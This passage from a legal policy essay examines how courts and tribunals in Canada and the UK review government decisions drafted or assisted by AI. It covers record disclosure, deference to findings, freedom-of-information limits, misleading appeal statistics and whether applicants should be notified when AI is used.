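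Under the rule Battista applied, a document belongs in the record if it is relevant to the error the applicant alleges. Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons ignored her evidence, and Battista could decide that by reading the reasons alongside the evidence. The rule works badly when the error is hidden. Arden would have to allege that her street had counted against her to get the documents that might prove it, but without them she has no reason to suspect it. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) describes the same difficulty: applicants bear the burden of proof but often can't get the information they need to meet it.

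An AI summary should be easier to bring into the record than a Chinook spreadsheet. Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, at least in its current form, didn't influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence". A language model that summarises an interview does rework the evidence. If an officer reads the summary instead of the transcript, she bases her decision on the summary, so a court can't easily dismiss it as a passing thought. The judge in the case about the cancelled humanities grants took a similarly broad view of the record.

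This is no help if the office has deleted the summary. Battista warned that the daily deletions "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. He also suggested that a court should consider the loss of relevant material when deciding whether the refusal was justified. An office using a language model should therefore keep its prompts and first outputs, the documents the model received and a note of the model version, at least until the time for a challenge has passed. Without these records, nobody can repeat the run that produced the letter.

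### Findings of fact that a court leaves alone

Even with a complete record, a judge on judicial review doesn't decide whether the official got the facts right. Under *Vavilov*, Canadian judges must refrain from "reweighing and reassessing" the evidence except in exceptional circumstances. Haghshenas disputed the officer's view that his expected profits were speculative, but Brown held that this was for the officer to assess. Courts defer partly to save time and partly because the original decision-maker is usually better placed to judge. Visa officers, for example, may know local conditions.

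A judge can still correct a finding that the file plainly contradicts. If a draft states that Samir Haddad gave no notice, and his notice is in the file, a judge will probably overturn the finding. But suppose his supervisor denies announcing that the day shift was full, and the draft adopts her account because it is more detailed. A sensible referee could have believed either of them, so a judge would probably let the finding stand, even if the referee had signed it without comparing the two accounts. The judge would then be deferring to a judgement no official had made, the problem Pasquale warned about in Nevada.

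Canadian courts also presume that an officer considered all the evidence. Mehrara asked the court to drop this presumption for files processed with Chinook, and Battista refused. He said the presumption shouldn't be hard to rebut when the reasons leave out important evidence. But a model can easily mention every important document, whether or not it considered them, and then challengers have no omission to point to.

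Applicants could instead show that an officer didn't have time to read the file. Ziaie Moayyed cites internal department figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary visa application. Battista gave little weight to a similar estimate in *Mehrara* because it rested on untested assumptions. An average also can't show what happened in one case, though questioning the officer might. Mehrara's side questioned the officer, who testified that she didn't know what Chinook's risk indicators were. A judge who knows that a model drafted a disputed finding could ask which parts of the evidence the official read, and use the answer to decide how much to defer.

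### Asking for the documents directly

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to learn how governments use technology. It recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead. Two British tribunal decisions show that such requests have limits too.

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning and AI in its fraud unit. In these documents, an authority sets out the risks a project poses to people's data. The department refused, then released redacted copies in February 2023. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), almost four years after his request.

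Hurfurt had to argue about passages he hadn't read, and the tribunal heard some of the evidence without him. It agreed with some of his concerns, finding the department's public notice about its use of data inadequate and its explanation of risks in the assessments poor. The department described two fraud prosecutions, but the tribunal saw no suggestion that either group had used inside knowledge of how the department processed data. It still thought that criminals would adapt if they knew what the department was watching.

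The appeal was partly useful, because the department released the risk scores and some further text during the hearing. The tribunal found that most of the remaining redactions didn't concern automated decisions or bias. Even with the full assessments, a claimant couldn't have learned why the system had flagged her.

Cost prevented disclosure in *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). Lotz had asked how the department chose when to move each claimant from older benefits to Universal Credit. The department sent him links and some further information, and the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information, decided that the department held nothing more. The First-tier Tribunal then questioned the department in more detail and learned that three teams held relevant information, including the selection criteria and the code.

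Lotz won his appeal but received no documents. A central government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work. The department had already spent 26.5 hours searching and estimated that extracting the code would take another 70. An office that keeps its prompts and criteria together would have less reason to refuse. The tribunal also noted that people have a right to the information an authority holds, even if it is inaccurate. A successful request may therefore still produce a wrong explanation.

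An asylum claimant who wants the summary of his own interview would probably do better to use his separate right to request his personal data, but he would first have to suspect that a summary existed.

### Why successful appeals understate error

Nobody can work out an authority's error rate from its tribunal results, though authorities sometimes point to how few of their decisions tribunals overturn. Suppose an office sends 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 (10%) are wrong, and 300 people appeal and 120 win. The office can truthfully say that tribunals overturned only 1.2% of its refusals, and its critics can truthfully say that it lost 40% of the appeals.

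Now suppose the office adopts a language model that writes more convincing letters, and half as many people appeal. If the success rate stays the same, tribunals will overturn only 60 refusals. The office will appear to have halved its errors, although it still makes 1,000.

Figures on applicants' final outcomes, like those Pasquale and Malgieri cite for US disability applicants, are more informative. Some applicants who eventually won may have become sicker or found new evidence after the first decision, so a reversal doesn't always mean that decision was wrong. But people who were wrongly refused and gave up appear in these figures as correct refusals, so an office also has to examine cases that nobody appealed.

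### Whether to tell every applicant

Haghshenas complained that he had received only a refusal letter, without the officer's notes, and Brown replied that he should have asked for them. Canada now sends the notes with most refusals. It began with temporary residence in July 2025 and added permanent residence in May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) states that the officer who made the decision writes the notes, but doesn't mention AI. Because the department may remove parts of the notes, it advises people going to court to state that they haven't received the reasons, even if they have the notes. The court can then request the complete version.

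Canada's federal directive also requires explanations of automated decisions, but a department that insists its software never makes decisions can argue that the requirement does not apply.

The UK instead has public bodies publish descriptions of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. When someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions about tools it planned to include, the department withheld the information, saying it intended to publish it later. The Information Commissioner rejected that argument in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025). But Arden couldn't learn from a public description of a tool whether the authority had used it on her application.

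An applicant can't learn from the Canadian notes or the UK descriptions that AI drafted the reasons in her particular case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to learn what role a system played, but they have to ask. Lewin and Clapp suggest that UK authorities should publish statements about their use of AI, but leave open whether the authorities should promise to notify the people affected.

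According to Karas, the court in *Hussein v. Canada* (2025) held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI and check the results, after a lawyer filed non-existent authorities generated by an AI research tool. It is hard to see why officials shouldn't also have to tell applicants when AI helped write a refusal.

A notice would give applicants a reason to request the summary or the prompt, and would let their lawyers look for the same mistake in other cases. It might also persuade a judge to look more closely. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect American courts not to question an agency's use of AI when its explanation of a new rule is adequate, unless something else suggests that it relied on AI too much. But they think a judge who already doubts the explanation may be more willing to reject it after learning that AI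 helped produce it.

The main objection is that a notice shifts the burden of checking to the applicant. Someone who reads "AI helped prepare this letter" still can't see a hidden factor or an omitted ground. She may not have a lawyer or read the language well, and she may come to distrust an accurate letter. If every letter carries the same sentence, people will soon ignore it. The office may also feel it has done its duty by giving notice. Haghshenas limits the legal value of a notice in Canada, because the use of AI isn't a ground for setting a decision aside.

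This is a good argument against a bare notice, but it hardly justifies secrecy. The authority should state in the notice what the tool did, such as summarising the interview or drafting the findings, and attach any summary the official used. It could show an asylum claimant the summary before the decision, in a language he understands, and he might notice the missing arrest within minutes. The official should still have to check the summary, and the authority shouldn't treat the claimant's silence as proof that it is correct.
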